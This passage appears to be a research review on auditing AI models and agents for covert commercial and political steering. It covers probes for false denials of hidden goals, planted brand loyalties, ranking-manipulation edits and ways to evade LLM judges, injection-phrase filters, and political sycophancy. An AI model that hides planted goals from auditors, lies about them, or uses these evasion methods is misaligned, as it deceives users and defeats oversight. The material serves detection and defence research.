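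### A cloud provider called Bird Labs

In *Telling FIBS*, Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026) describe the closest brand equivalent of the politician study. They trained a 27-billion-parameter model to steer users who asked about renting computer chips toward Bird Labs, a fictional cloud provider. The model did this only if the system prompt said that the user was an enterprise customer, and it denied having this goal. With users on the free tier, it behaved like the original model.

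The researchers tried to detect false denials with a probe, a small classifier that runs on a model's internal activity. They trained it on more than 150,000 conversations, labelled by whether the model was saying something it had reason to believe was false. An auditor asks the model whether it has a particular hidden goal, and if the model denies it, the probe classifies the denial as honest or dishonest.

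For enterprise customers, the probe caught 94% of the false denials and wrongly flagged 2% of honest denials. On the free tier, it caught only 2% of the same false denials, no better than chance. Hollinsworth and colleagues suggest that the model in its free-tier role may not "believe" that it has the goal, in which case there is no lie for the probe to detect. An auditor who tested the model as an ordinary free user would probably have cleared it.

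An auditor using the probe still has to search, because the question has to name Bird Labs. The probe did well on most of eight models with hidden goals, but a simpler check did about as well overall. It compared how likely the model was to answer "yes" or "no" when asked whether it had responded truthfully. Neither method would expose a model that favours a brand without internally representing that it does so, which may well be the case with an ordinary bias from training.

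### Planted behaviour and real models

Researchers planted every brand preference and secret loyalty in these audits, and most of the models were small by current standards. Researchers usually plant such behaviour through brief, narrow training, which can leave unusually clear traces. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) notes that results vary with how the model was trained, and that it is unclear whether the gains from white-box tools carry over to behaviour that arose naturally. A patient attacker might also hide a preference better than the researchers did.

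Auditors can also test their methods on behaviour they didn't plant by using models developed in China, which often repeat the government's position on sensitive subjects. Haselhorst and colleagues' method gave a much weaker signal on these models than on planted backdoors. Politically sensitive topics stood out clearly in a Qwen model but hardly at all in a DeepSeek one, both with about 7 billion parameters. Hollinsworth and colleagues' probes did far better. In all but the smallest of six models, they almost always gave a false political answer a higher score than a truthful one. However, their task was easier, because they scored single answers to questions the researchers already knew were sensitive.

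Haselhorst and colleagues stress that their comparison can't establish whether anyone installed the censorship deliberately. Finding a political leaning in a model's internal activity can't establish this either. *The Neutral Mask* (2026) examined an ordinary model's activity as it processed 190,491 tweets by members of the US Congress, and found a direction in that activity that separates the two parties. The model's own output tended toward one side of this direction, although the text took no political stance. An auditor who found this in a suspect model might take it for a planted loyalty unless they had also checked models that nobody suspects.

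## Detectors that flag suspicious inputs and answers

Auditing a model takes many conversations or access to its weights. A detector works faster, checking one text at a time, such as a product listing before the agent reads it or an answer before the user reads it. A platform could run one on every listing and reply. Since most people fail to notice steering, a reliable automatic warning would be very useful.

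Checking inputs can stop a doctored listing before it affects anyone, but it misses steering that comes from the system prompt or the model's training. Checking answers can catch steering from any source, because the detector looks at the result. However, an answer doesn't show what the agent left out. If steering made the agent omit the best watch, for example, every sentence in the answer could still look normal.

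### Phrases, perplexity and judges

The simplest input detector searches each text for known injection phrases, such as commands to disregard earlier instructions, and blocks or flags any match. It needs almost no computing power, but it misses injections that have been paraphrased or translated, and it wrongly flags articles that quote an injection to warn readers about it. The keyword search for planted "Summarize with AI" links had the same two weaknesses.

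A perplexity filter looks for improbable wording instead of particular phrases. A language model reads the text and gives each token a probability based on the tokens before it. With p₁ to pₙ as those probabilities,

perplexity = (p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ)^(−1/n).

If the model gives every token in a text a probability of 1/20, the text's perplexity is 20, the same as if each token were picked at random from 20 equally likely ones. Ordinary product copy is fairly predictable, so its perplexity is low. Researchers proposed perplexity filters mainly to catch the strings that attackers compute from a model's weights, which are often close to gibberish and have high perplexity.

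An LLM judge is a language model that reads a text and answers a question about it, such as whether a listing contains material meant to influence a ranking system. It responds to meaning, so rewording an instruction helps an attacker less. The judge's probability of answering "yes" serves as a score, and the operator flags texts that score above a chosen threshold. A lower threshold catches more doctored texts but also wrongly flags more honest ones. Because the judge reads the attacker's text, an attacker can try to manipulate the judge as well as the agent.

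### Fifteen ways to raise a listing

Nimase, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *GEO-BENCH*, compared 15 methods of raising an item's rank and tested all three kinds of filter on them. They used 729 items, mostly products, in lists of seven to ten. For each method they edited one item's description, had a model rank the list in ten random orders, and took the item's median rank. Their measure is

rank gain = (rank before − rank after) / (number of items − 1),

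so a gain of 0.1 is about one place in a list of ten.

Three of the methods use the ranking model's weights to compute a string of tokens, which the attacker adds to the description. Two others have a second model write a persuasive passage. Zero-Shot writes it in a single attempt, while TAP tries many versions on the ranking model and develops the best. The remaining ten methods rewrite the whole description in a fixed style, such as a more authoritative tone, without using the ranking model.

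The study's keyword filter contains 24 words and 54 phrases, from "best" to direct orders to list an item first. It flagged 6% of the original descriptions, so the researchers set the judge's threshold to flag 6% of them too. The table shows results for ten versions of the methods, with Llama 3.1 8B as the ranking model. The last column shows results for the keyword filter and the judge together, at a setting that flags 10% of the originals.

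| Edit | Rank gain | Flagged by keywords | Flagged by judge | Gain left after judge | Gain left after both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RAF (uses weights) | 0.026 | 21% | 55% | −0.002 | −0.003 |
| StealthRank (uses weights) | 0.031 | 54% | 100% | 0 | 0 |
| Zero-Shot passage | 0.053 | 37% | 15% | 0.046 | 0.030 |
| TAP, passages by Llama 8B | 0.179 | 44% | 60% | 0.074 | 0.054 |
| TAP, passages by Qwen 14B | 0.177 | 43% | 22% | 0.136 | 0.081 |
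| Rewrite combining all styles | 0.125 | 74% | 31% | 0.108 | 0.015 |
| Rewrite adding quotations | 0.105 | 40% | 76% | 0.020 | 0.007 |
| Rewrite adding statistics | 0.090 | 19% | 74% | 0.021 | 0.022 |
| Authoritative rewrite | 0.083 | 31% | 10% | 0.078 | 0.043 |
| Rewrite with a summary for AI readers | 0.079 | 39% | 18% | 0.075 | 0.046 |

The methods that use the model's weights gained least and were the easiest to catch. They raised a description's perplexity by a factor of 1.6 to 9, and the judge removed all their gain. The researchers computed the strings without knowing the exact ranking prompt, so an attacker who knew it might do better. Still, Yin and colleagues also found that such methods rarely succeeded.

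Every other edit in the table lowered perplexity. To a perplexity filter, the doctored listings looked more natural than the honest ones.

How well the judge detects rewrites depends heavily on the measure used. Given an original description and one from the rewrite that combines all styles, it scored the rewrite higher about 91% of the time. But many originals also scored fairly high, so at a threshold that flagged only 6% of originals, the judge caught 31% of these rewrites. The rewrites it caught had mostly failed to raise the item anyway, so the rewriting method kept 0.108 of its 0.125 gain.

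The keyword filter and the judge caught different edits, and when both were used, no rewriting style gained more than 0.046. Together they also flagged one honest description in ten, and that rate may not hold elsewhere. When the researchers set the judge's threshold to flag 5% of originals in four of their five collections, it flagged 43% of those in the fifth, a set of product catalogues. The keyword filter flagged 20% of originals in a collection that included news and debate articles, where words such as "first" and "must" are common.

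The ranking models in the study are small or old by current standards, so the sizes of the gains are weak evidence about today's shopping agents. GPT-4o-mini was the hardest to influence, with no gain above 0.099. The measured gains also depended heavily on the scoring software. The same StealthRank texts averaged a gain of 0.25 under StealthRank's own evaluation script and 0.05 under the common one.

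### Why good copy leaves little to flag

A detector can only use differences between doctored and honest text, and a fluent rewrite leaves few. Honest sellers also call their products the best, hire copywriters and use language models to improve their prose. The difference between an honest claim and a dishonest one is often whether it is true, which a detector can't establish from the listing alone. It can identify an added quotation or percentage, but checking whether somebody invented it requires other sources.

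Even a fact check would pass the claim that a product is free of "blizyester", because the claim is true and the deception is on other web pages, which a filter for listings does not scan.

The benchmark also counts every edited description as a positive case, whether or not the edit misleads anyone. The judge flags 74% of the rewrites that add statistics, but this shows only that it can tell edited text from unedited text. Some of those rewrites may have given buyers useful information, and if a product rises because its listing now states the battery life, nobody has been steered. Nimase and colleagues used no human raters and leave open whether the edits made descriptions more or less relevant to a reader.

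None of the attackers in this comparison tried to evade the judge, although one was told to avoid promotional words (44% of its passages contained one anyway). An attacker who does try can avoid most flags, as Bagga and colleagues showed with their optimiser. High detection rates, such as that of Yin and colleagues' filter for persuasive text, mostly apply to attacks that the detector's makers have already seen.

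### Looking for hidden intentions in answers

In *Unknown Unknowns*, Srivastav, Pape and Schönherr (2026) tested detectors on answers. They define a hidden intention as a covert, goal-directed pattern in a model's output that can manipulate what users believe or do. They sort these patterns into ten categories, including commercial and political manipulation. The other eight are strategic vagueness, unjustified authority, excessive caution, invented consensus, unsafe code, mirroring of the user's beliefs, emotional manipulation, and disinformation.

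The researchers first looked for examples in existing models. They gave three models five prompts for each category, and every model produced at least one answer that human annotators assigned to that category. Such labels can be uncertain. In one commercial example, a very small DeepSeek model was asked to choose between Chevrolet and Dongfeng for someone who wanted a cheap, sturdy car, and it wrote "Cheapskate Chevrolet". The researchers read this as disparagement that steers the buyer toward Dongfeng, but it could equally be a weak model's slip, prompted by the word "cheap" in the question.

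The testbed used two small open models to generate answers with known labels. Role instructions made the models act on a hidden intention whenever a question was about a chosen topic, and they answered normally otherwise. In the commercial category, the models promoted Mercedes when asked about cars and, in a second version, Lenovo when asked about laptops. In the political category, they promoted far-right views on immigration or far-left views on equality. Each category had 400 answers, about half of them manipulative. Annotators checked 40 answers per category, and their majority verdict matched the intended label in 95% of the commercial cases and all the political ones.

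Simple classifiers failed early because they learned to recognise the topic, so a classifier trained on one version of a category did badly on the other. The researchers then tried LLM judges under two conditions. In one, they described the kind of manipulation to look for, and in the other they asked only whether the answer was manipulative in some way. The table gives the results for four of the judges.

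| Judge and category | Missed, told what to look for | False alarms, told | Missed, not told | False alarms, not told |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1, commercial | 32% | 13% | 3.5% | 32% |
| GPT-5.4, commercial | 51% | 17.5% | 13.5% | 26.5% |
| o3, commercial | 64% | 8.5% | 44% | 11% |
| Claude Opus 4, commercial | 17.5% | 14.5% | 0% | 83% |
| GPT-4.1, political | 2% | 1% | 1.5% | 25% |
| GPT-5.4, political | 4% | 0.6% | 4% | 10% |
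| o3, political | 3% | 1% | 24% | 0.5% |
| Claude Opus 4, political | 2% | 1% | 0% | 94% |

The political results look excellent when the judges are told what to look for, but extremist views are easy to spot. A slight difference in tone toward two parties would be a much harder and more realistic test. The commercial cases are closer to ordinary steering, since praise for a Mercedes resembles any other car recommendation, and the judges did far worse on them.

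Describing commercial manipulation to these four judges made them miss more of it. Perhaps the description led them to look for signs of a sponsor or a comparison rigged in one product's favour, while the general question let them flag any pushy answer. Across all ten categories, though, the description usually helped. GPT-4.1 missed 12% of manipulative answers and wrongly flagged 10% of clean ones when told what to look for, compared with 20% missed and 19% wrongly flagged without the description.

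The commercial test also seems to leave out the most important comparison. The models promoted Mercedes in every answer about cars, and the clean answers came from questions on other subjects, so a judge never had to tell a planted recommendation of a Mercedes from one a model made because the car suited the buyer or because the model had picked up a bias toward the brand in training.

### From error rates to precision

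About half the answers in the testbed were manipulative. In real use the share may be much smaller, and this changes what a flag means. Let π be the share of answers that are steered, m the share of steered answers that the detector misses, and f the share of clean answers that it wrongly flags. Out of N answers, Nπ are steered and the detector flags Nπ(1 − m) of them. It also flags N(1 − π)f of the clean ones. Precision is the steered share of everything flagged, so N cancels and

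precision = π(1 − m) / [π(1 − m) + (1 − π)f].

By Bayes' rule, a judge's precision depends on how common steered answers are. When told what to look for, GPT-4.1 on average misses 12% of steered answers (m) and flags 10% of clean ones (f). If 1% of 10,000 answers were steered, it would flag 88 of the 100 steered answers and 990 of the 9,900 clean ones. Its precision would be 88/1,078, or 8.2%, so about eleven of every twelve flags would be false. If only 0.1% were steered, it would flag about 9 steered answers and 999 clean ones, and its precision would fall below 1%. On a test set where half the answers are steered, the same judge has a precision of 90%.

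The same calculation for the separate categories, again with 100 steered answers among 10,000, gives these results for GPT-4.1.

| Case | Steered answers flagged | Clean answers flagged | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commercial, told what to look for | 68 | 1,287 | 5% |
| Commercial, not told | 97 | 3,168 | 3% |
| Political, told what to look for | 98 | 102 | 49% |
| Political, not told | 99 | 2,437 | 4% |

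The 49% precision is uncertain because it depends on a false positive rate of 1%, estimated from only two wrongly flagged answers among about 195. If the true rate were 3%, precision would be about 25%.

Catching more steered answers would raise precision only slightly. When 1% of answers are steered, a judge that caught all of them but still flagged 10% of clean answers would have a precision of 9.2% instead of 8.2%. For half the flags to be correct, GPT-4.1's false positive rate would have to fall from 10% to about 0.9%, or to 0.09% if only 0.1% of answers were steered.

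Nobody knows what share of answers is steered, and it surely varies. If an operator tells its assistant to favour a sponsor in every conversation about flights, nearly all that assistant's flight advice may be steered, and most flags on it will be correct. But a search across all assistants' answers would mostly turn up false alarms.

### Newer judges and reasoning models

Srivastav and colleagues found that newer models and models that reason before answering were not consistently better at detecting manipulation. When not told what to look for, GPT-5.4 wrongly flagged fewer clean answers than GPT-4.1 (10% on average, against 19%) but missed more manipulative ones (27%, against 20%). Among reasoning models, o3 missed 52% of manipulative answers, while Claude Opus 4 missed only 2% but wrongly flagged 66% of clean ones. Most of the companies don't reveal their models' full reasoning, but the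 researchers could read that of one open model, Qwen's QwQ-32B, and found that its reasoning often led it to judge a manipulative answer harmless.

The study compares judges mainly by F1, a score that combines precision (the share of flagged answers that are actually manipulative) with the share of manipulative answers caught. On the balanced test set, o3 has the lowest F1 of the ten judges in the main comparison when not told what to look for, but it wrongly flags only 3% of clean answers. If 1% of answers are manipulative, its precision would be about 14%, compared with 7% for GPT-5.4, 4% for GPT-4.1 and 1.5% for Claude Opus 4. An auditor with limited time might well prefer o3 despite its low F1, provided that missing half the manipulative answers is acceptable.

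As a compromise, the researchers gave the judge all ten definitions at once, testing this with three models. The average F1 fell between those of the other two conditions, but the effects on individual categories were erratic. With the full list, GPT-4.1 flagged 88% of the clean answers in the political set, while GPT-5.4 flagged 6%.

The researchers regard their test as a best case, because the manipulation is overt, each answer stands alone, and each contains one intended category. Real steering can be subtler and can build up over a long conversation. However, the test may overstate the number of false alarms. Some may be correct detections, since an answer can contain a second kind of manipulation that its label doesn't mention. Small models also wrote the clean answers, which may be clumsier than a good assistant's and therefore look more suspicious. Judges newer than GPT-5.4 may do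 better, but they would have to produce far fewer false alarms to change the conclusion from the arithmetic.

### Advertisements inserted into answers

Detectors are much better at finding advertisements that software has inserted into a finished answer. Touché, a series of research competitions, has run a task on this since 2025. Its *Advertisement in Retrieval-Augmented Generation 2026* has three parts: deciding whether an answer contains an advertisement, marking the passage, and rewriting the answer without it.

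The task's public dataset contains 44,727 answers from AI search services such as Perplexity and Microsoft Copilot, mostly to commercial questions. Language models added an advertisement to 13,996 of these answers. In one example, a user asks for a cheap cold-brew coffee maker. The answer makes three reasonable suggestions, then praises a particular company's bottle for cold-brew tea.

Some of the competition's organisers tested how well detectors work when advertisers change their style. In *Detecting RAG Advertisements Across Advertising Styles*, Heineking, Pertsch and colleagues (2026) trained seven detectors on the public data. They then had models write new advertisements for the same products in four styles, each either overt or covert and either emotional or rational. They repeated the test with advertisements written by newer models.

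The best detector, a fairly small language model trained to mark each word that belongs to an advertisement, had an F1 of 0.997 on the original test set and 0.992 on covert advertisements by newer models. Scores fell much further for a smaller model that compares pairs of sentences, from 0.957 to 0.760, and for a random forest, a simple classifier light enough to run on a phone, from 0.898 to 0.554. Every detector was worse at finding covert advertisements than overt ones.

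About 31% of the answers in the test set contain an advertisement, so these scores also need adjusting for settings where advertisements are rarer. The best detector's precision of 99.5% implies around ten false alarms among 4,316 clean answers, or roughly 0.2%. If 1% of answers contained an advertisement, about 82% of its flags would be correct. If 0.1% did, about 31% would be correct. That is good enough for practical use and far better than the general judges.

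The task is also much narrower. Each advertisement is a passage that a model added to a finished answer, with a beginning and an end, and the detector learned from thousands like it. Heineking and colleagues point out that advertisers could instead pay to shift the probability of each word as the model writes. That would spread the influence through the whole answer. An advertisement detector has nothing to mark when a chatbot steers people by describing the other products flatly, as in Salvi and colleagues' e-book experiment. Deleting a marked passage also would not restore a better product that the agent had left out.

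All these advertisements are synthetic, because no public collection of real ones existed. In the 2025 round of the competition, teams also wrote advertisements, which gives some idea of what a determined advertiser could do. According to Touché's *Advertisement in Retrieval-Augmented Generation 2025* (2025), the organisers scored each team by the share of its advertisements that a trained classifier missed. Dutta, Majumdar and colleagues (2025), in *IU-NLP at Touché*, trained a small model to prefer wording that an LLM judge found hard to spot. With this modest effort, 29% of the team's advertisements got past the classifier.

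The same paper's abstract reports F1 scores of 0.99 to 1.00 for the team's own detectors, but its table of test results lists 0.773 and 0.511. Nearly 98% of the flags from the detector that scored 0.511 were correct, but it found only 35% of the advertisements.

### What the flags are useful for

A flag with a precision of 8% can't justify removing a listing or accusing a company, but reviewers can use it to choose which answers to read first. In the example with 10,000 answers, a reviewer who reads only the 1,078 flagged ones could find up to 88 of the 100 steered answers. At a minute per answer, this takes 18 hours, compared with 167 hours for reading them all. To judge whether an answer was steered, the reviewer needs to see more than the answer itself, such as the sources the agent read.

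Detectors are most reliable against known patterns. Phrase lists catch copied injections, perplexity filters catch computed strings, and trained classifiers catch familiar kinds of advertisements. They don't stop a careful attacker, but they block the easiest methods, and a platform can add new patterns as they appear. Combining detectors helps if they fail on different texts, as keywords and the judge did in GEO-BENCH. Similar detectors tend to miss the same texts. Heineking and colleagues found that, on average, 45% of the advertisements missed by at least one of two similar sentence classifiers were missed by both.

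Flags also become more informative when a platform counts them by source. Suppose a detector flags 6% of honest listings and 31% of doctored ones, as the judge in GEO-BENCH did for the rewrite that combined all styles. With 20 listings each, an honest seller would expect about one flag and a seller who had doctored all of them would expect about six. If the flags are independent, about one in a thousand honest sellers would get six or more. The method fails for the authoritative rewrite, which the judge flagged 10% of the time, because a seller who used it on all 20 listings would expect about two flags, too close to the honest seller's one to tell them apart.

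Independence is a strong assumption, since a seller usually writes all its listings in one style. An honest company with a boastful house style could collect as many flags as a dishonest one. A high count is therefore a reason to examine a seller or website more closely. An investigator can also remove that specific source and give the agent the same request again.

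## Telling injected steering from ordinary bias by controlled comparison

A simple controlled comparison is to remove a suspect source and repeat the request, so that only one suspected cause changes between runs. This measures how the text affects the agent's choice, so it can expose fluent or truthful steering that a detector, which assesses how the text looks, would not flag. However, it takes many runs, and the investigator has to know what to change and be able to change it.

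| Comparison | Cause tested | Access needed | What stays unexplained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replace the suspect text with plain facts | The wording of a listing or web page | Control over what the agent reads | Who wrote the text and why; other pages making the same claims |
| Swap brand names between products | The name itself | The same | Whether the model learned the preference from ordinary text or somebody planted it |
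| Shuffle the order | Position in the list | The same | Who set the original order, and on what grounds |
| Remove a saved note | Memory | The user's account | Whether the user or an outsider caused the note |
| Change the system prompt | The operator's instructions | The operator's cooperation | Who approved the instructions; text added elsewhere |
| Use an earlier version of the model | Something that changed between versions | A version that still runs | Which of many changes was responsible |
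| Use another company's model | A preference peculiar to one model | Several models with the same inputs | Preferences that the models share |

### Changing one thing at a time

Deleting a suspect passage also shortens the listing, which can affect the ranking by itself. A better test is to replace the passage with a plain statement of the same facts at about the same length.

Swapping names takes similar care, because a large name effect among identical products is weak evidence that somebody planted it. *Incumbent Advantage* tested the dominance of well-known brands with ten skincare products that had the same rating, price, reviews and ingredients. One had a real brand name, and the other nine had invented names that the researchers had checked against web searches and the models' own knowledge. The real brand won all 670 trials, but an invented brand needed a rating only about 0.075 stars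 higher to win half the time.

A controlled comparison needs to shuffle the order of the products. Allouah and colleagues found that three models all favoured the top row of a shop page but preferred different columns, and that telling them to ignore position left most of the effect in place.

An investigator with several suspects can also vary them all at random at once. Allouah and colleagues generated 500 versions of a shop page for each product category, with random positions, badges and small changes to prices and ratings. They gave each product j a score Uⱼ, the sum of its features' contributions, and chose the contributions that best fitted the agent's choices under the formula

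P(agent picks j) = exp(Uⱼ) / [exp(U₁) + … + exp(U₈)].

For a product with a 10% chance of selection, a "Sponsored" badge lowered the chance to between 7.9% and 8.9%, depending on the model. An "Overall Pick" badge raised it to between 19.9% and 42.6%. Because the researchers assigned the badges at random, differences in product quality can't explain these effects.

This formula assumes that a feature contributes the same amount whatever the other features are, which is often false. *A Framework for Studying AI Agent Behavior* (2025), which covers 17 models, reports that agents became much more sensitive to price when the products had equal ratings.

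### Starting early enough

A comparison can miss steering if it starts too late in the conversation. *Selective Elicitation as a Commercial Influence Channel* (Li, 2026) simulates an assistant that asks the user one question and then recommends one of two products. The sponsorship can influence the question, but the part that makes the recommendation never receives information about which product is sponsored, so a test of that part alone would find no steering.

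In one example, the assistant asks whether comfort or battery life matters more in headphones, but doesn't ask about the feature on which the less comfortable pair is better. One user cares most about comfort and another about the omitted feature, but both rank comfort above battery life. They therefore give the same answer and get the same recommendation, which is right only for the first user. Nobody could tell from the transcripts which user got the wrong recommendation.

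Li reran the whole conversation with different instructions for the question the assistant asks, with each product in turn as the sponsored one. Across 40 cases, telling the assistant that the platform would profit from one product changed no choices. When Li explicitly instructed it to ask about the sponsored product's strength and omit the rival's, the share of sponsored choices rose from 40% to 70%. All the cases came from one simple template with simulated users, so these figures don't predict the effect in real shops.

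### A laptop brand at the top of the list

Suppose an agent compares seven laptops and keeps putting one from brand A in its top two. The shop lists that laptop first, its description is full of praise, and the agent's memory contains a note that the user trusts brand A. An investigator copies the set-up, saves the search results so every run uses the same ones, and runs the agent 1,340 times in each condition. The table gives invented results, with each change added to the ones above it.

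| Condition | Brand A in top two | Change in points |
|---|---|---|
| Original set-up | 66% | |
| Order shuffled in every run | 60% | −6 |
| Note about brand A removed | 49% | −11 |
| Sales copy replaced with plain facts | 41% | −8 |
| Brand name replaced with an invented one | 34% | −7 |
| All laptops given the same specifications | 28.6% | −5.4 |

The design guarantees the last figure, 2/7, if the laptops are indistinguishable and appear in random order. Running this condition is still a useful check, because a different result would mean that something, such as a model number, still identifies brand A.

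On these figures, the laptop's specifications add about 5 points. This is the model's rating of the laptop's merit, and someone would have to test the laptops to check it. The name adds 7 points, which could be an ordinary bias or a preference someone trained into the model. The listing's wording adds 8 points, and the saved note adds 11.

These shares depend on the order in which the investigator removes the causes, because the note and the sales copy both raise the rate and either can produce much of the increase alone. Suppose that replacing the copy while keeping the note lowers the rate only from 60% to 57%. With 1,340 runs per condition, the margin of error for a difference is just under 4 points, so an investigator who tested only the copy might have ruled it out as a cause.

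The investigator has to run all four combinations of note and copy to see this. It takes about four times as many total runs to detect that one cause changes the effect of another as it does to detect a simple effect of the same size.

### How many runs it takes

Let p₀ and p₁ again be the top-2 rates without and with the suspected cause. For independent runs, the number needed in each arm, meaning each of the two conditions, is about

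n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₀(1 − p₀) + p₁(1 − p₁)] / (p₁ − p₀)².

The 1.96 limits false alarms to 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real difference. Detecting a rise from 28.6% to 38.6% takes about 350 runs per arm. Detecting a 5-point rise takes about 1,340, because halving the effect roughly quadruples the runs needed.

Many experiments are smaller than this. Allouah and colleagues had a model rewrite one product's description and compared 200 runs before the change with 200 after. The product's share of choices rose by an average of 2.7 to 5.6 percentage points, depending on the buying agent, but the change was statistically significant in only a quarter of the combinations of product and agent. If eight products each started with an equal 12.5% share, a comparison of this size with independent runs would miss a 5-point rise about 70% of the time. The nonsignificant results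 in the other three quarters are therefore poor evidence that the rewrite had no effect.

Pairing the runs makes a comparison more sensitive. Davidson and colleagues compared each item's rank with and without the added claim, keeping its rivals and position the same. A paired comparison needs about 7.84 × (d − δ²)/δ² pairs, where d is the share of pairs in which the outcome changes and δ is the net rise. With d = 26% and a 10-point rise, that is about 200 pairs, instead of 350 independent runs per arm. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) reports that combining pairing with averaging over repeated answers reduced noise several-fold in its examples.

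Repeating one request 350 times shows a lot about how an agent answers that request but little about how it gives laptop advice in general. In *Clash of Languages*, Amayuelas, Siatras and colleagues (2026) had 11 models write about 14 political topics in 16 languages, with ten differently worded prompts for each neutral text. Differences among those ten prompts accounted for 88% of the variation in where the texts fell between the two sides, and removing the randomness from the models' output didn't change this. An investigator who wants a general result should therefore spread the runs across many wordings and use each wording in both arms of the comparison.

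Testing many brands creates false alarms. At the 5% level, a test of 100 unsteered brands will wrongly flag about five. The simplest correction divides the 5% by the number of brands, so each brand's result must be significant at the 0.05% level. Detecting a 10-point rise then takes about 820 runs per arm instead of 350. *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (2026) recommends the same kind of correction for leaderboards, which compare many pairs of models at once. Screening all the brands first and retesting only the suspicious ones saves effort, but the retest needs fresh runs.

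### Mirrored political prompts

The political counterpart of a brand swap is a pair of mirrored prompts, which make the same request from opposing sides. For example, an investigator might ask for one essay in favour of a party's health policy and another in favour of its rival's, then compare their depth, evidence and tone.

Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) describes a test with 1,350 such pairs on 150 topics. A language model grades whether the two answers are equally helpful, whether they acknowledge opposing views, and whether the tested model refuses. On equal helpfulness, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 97%, Grok 4 96%, two Claude models 95% and 94%, GPT-5 89% and Llama 4 66%. These models are now old, and the comparison was not fully controlled, because Claude, Grok and Llama ran with their system prompts while GPT-5 and Gemini had none.

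In *Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training*, Phan, Kim and colleagues (2026) looked for subtler differences. They paired 50 topics, such as Obama with Reagan and gun control with Second Amendment rights, and asked models to argue for and against each. In one example, GPT-5.5 wrote a long critique of Christianity but declined to attack Islam as a whole, offering instead to criticise particular doctrines and movements.

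The researchers used two measures. For sentiment consistency, a judge reads both answers together and looks for 38 techniques, such as adding caveats to only one side. For helpfulness consistency, the judge scores each answer separately, and the researchers average the scores. Despite its name, the second measure doesn't compare the sides, so a model that fully helped one side and half helped the other would score the same as one that gave both sides three quarters of the possible help.

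The measures are useful together because a model can do well on either one by behaving badly. It can look balanced by hedging on everything, which isn't helpful, or it can be helpful by arguing for whatever the user asks, possibly with slanted rhetoric for each side.

Phan and colleagues then trained Qwen3-14B, a small open model, to do better on both. For each topic in one set of prompts, Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote a left-leaning and a right-leaning answer. Qwen earned the highest reward for an answer midway between them, provided it was also helpful. On a second set, the reward depended on helpfulness alone. Training used about 1,000 prompts, and a different model, GPT-5.5, judged the results.

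| Model | Sentiment consistency | Helpfulness consistency |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B before training | 20.9% | 51.6% |
| Qwen3-14B after training | 61.5% | 95.1% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 47.4% | 87.6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 40.5% | 72.8% |
| GPT-5.5 | 38.0% | 76.3% |

Training greatly reduced the differences in rhetoric, but many remain at 61.5%. The improvement carried over to Anthropic's differently worded mirrored prompts, where Qwen's score rose from 82% to 98%. Both tests mainly cover American politics and single answers.

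Mirrored prompts can miss bias elsewhere, such as in the slanted advice that Pradhan and colleagues measured. An answer can also include both sides and still be unbalanced. *Measuring Argument Salience in LLM Responses* (2026) reports that all eight models it covers gave more emphasis to economically left-wing and socially libertarian arguments. The evaluation in OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* excludes web search, so it would not detect steering through planted pages.

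### Symmetry and accuracy

Swapping the names of two laptops leaves their specifications unchanged, but Obama and Reagan have different records, so a fair critic might treat them differently. Uneven answers about the two presidents may therefore reflect facts that perfectly even answers would hide. Rewarding the midpoint between two partisan answers can also hide the facts, because one answer may be closer to the truth. Phan and colleagues acknowledge that the midpoint on an issue isn't necessarily the consensus position, and they warn that if the two reference answers are lopsided, the trained model will learn a lopsided idea of balance.

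One response is to require symmetry only where people disagree about values. Stray, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval*, included whether to support carbon taxes, but not whether climate change is happening. They define a neutral answer as one that both sides approve of equally and as highly as possible. In their study, 7,434 Americans rated answers on 20 issues. Answers with a paragraph from each side came closest to this standard most often, and their approval was less than 10% lower than that of answers that agreed with the reader.

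Both sides may also like an answer that leaves out an awkward fact, so their approval doesn't show that it is accurate. *Political Neutrality in AI Is Impossible* (2025) argues that true neutrality is unattainable and developers can only approximate it. Detecting steering doesn't require perfect neutrality, though. An investigator who suspects a planted page or an altered system prompt can measure how much it changes the answer, even if the original answer was already biased.

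### Who seems to be asking

That starting point depends on who the model infers is asking. Törnberg and Schimmel (2026), in *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor*, collected 30,990 responses from six models to three standard sets of political questions. When given no information about the asker, all six leaned left. On the 500 survey questions that most divided Americans by party, 70% to 77% of each model's answers were closer to Democrats' answers than to Republicans'.

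The researchers then added one sentence in which the asker claimed to be a conservative Republican. The share fell by 28 to 62 percentage points, to between 14% and 43%, and all six models answered more like Republicans. When the asker claimed to be a progressive Democrat, the share rose only to between 85% and 93%. Törnberg and Schimmel measured the distance between the models' answers and those of real voters, and by that measure found the rightward shift to be eight times the leftward one. The ratio is smaller for the raw shares, which had less room to rise than to fall.

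To explain the imbalance, the researchers asked the models what the person asking wanted to hear. When the asker stated no identity, the models chose the answer more typical of Democrats 75% of the time, close to the 87% when the asker claimed to be a progressive. When asked to describe the likely asker, the models named a researcher, pollster or academic in 94% of replies. The models may therefore have leaned left partly because they were responding as if a left-leaning researcher were testing them.

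The models may instead have taken "as a conservative Republican" as an instruction to answer like one. Törnberg and Schimmel object that the models that started furthest left moved furthest right, which they wouldn't expect from models committed to a position. But those models also had the most room to move, and there were only six of them. The researchers accept that instruction-following probably explains part of the shift.

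No prompt is clearly neutral, so Törnberg and Schimmel recommend repeating audits with different askers. A controlled comparison should use the same asker in both arms and then be repeated with other askers, because a planted page might change the answers given to a conservative user but not those given to a progressive one. *The Neutral Mask* points out that forced-choice questions prevent a balanced answer, so part of the measured lean may also come from the questionnaire format.

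### When there is no clean reference

Comparing a suspect model with another company's model assumes that the second is unsteered and independent, but models tend to make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that on one leaderboard, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. More accurate models had more strongly correlated errors. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports an average correlation of 0.77 between three models' forecasting errors, compared with 0.1 to 0.3 for people.

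Models from different developers can also share political leanings. Amayuelas and colleagues tested 11 models from nine developers. All of them treated opposing sides least evenly on gender, immigration and climate change, and they leaned in the same direction. Switching models would not reveal such a shared bias.

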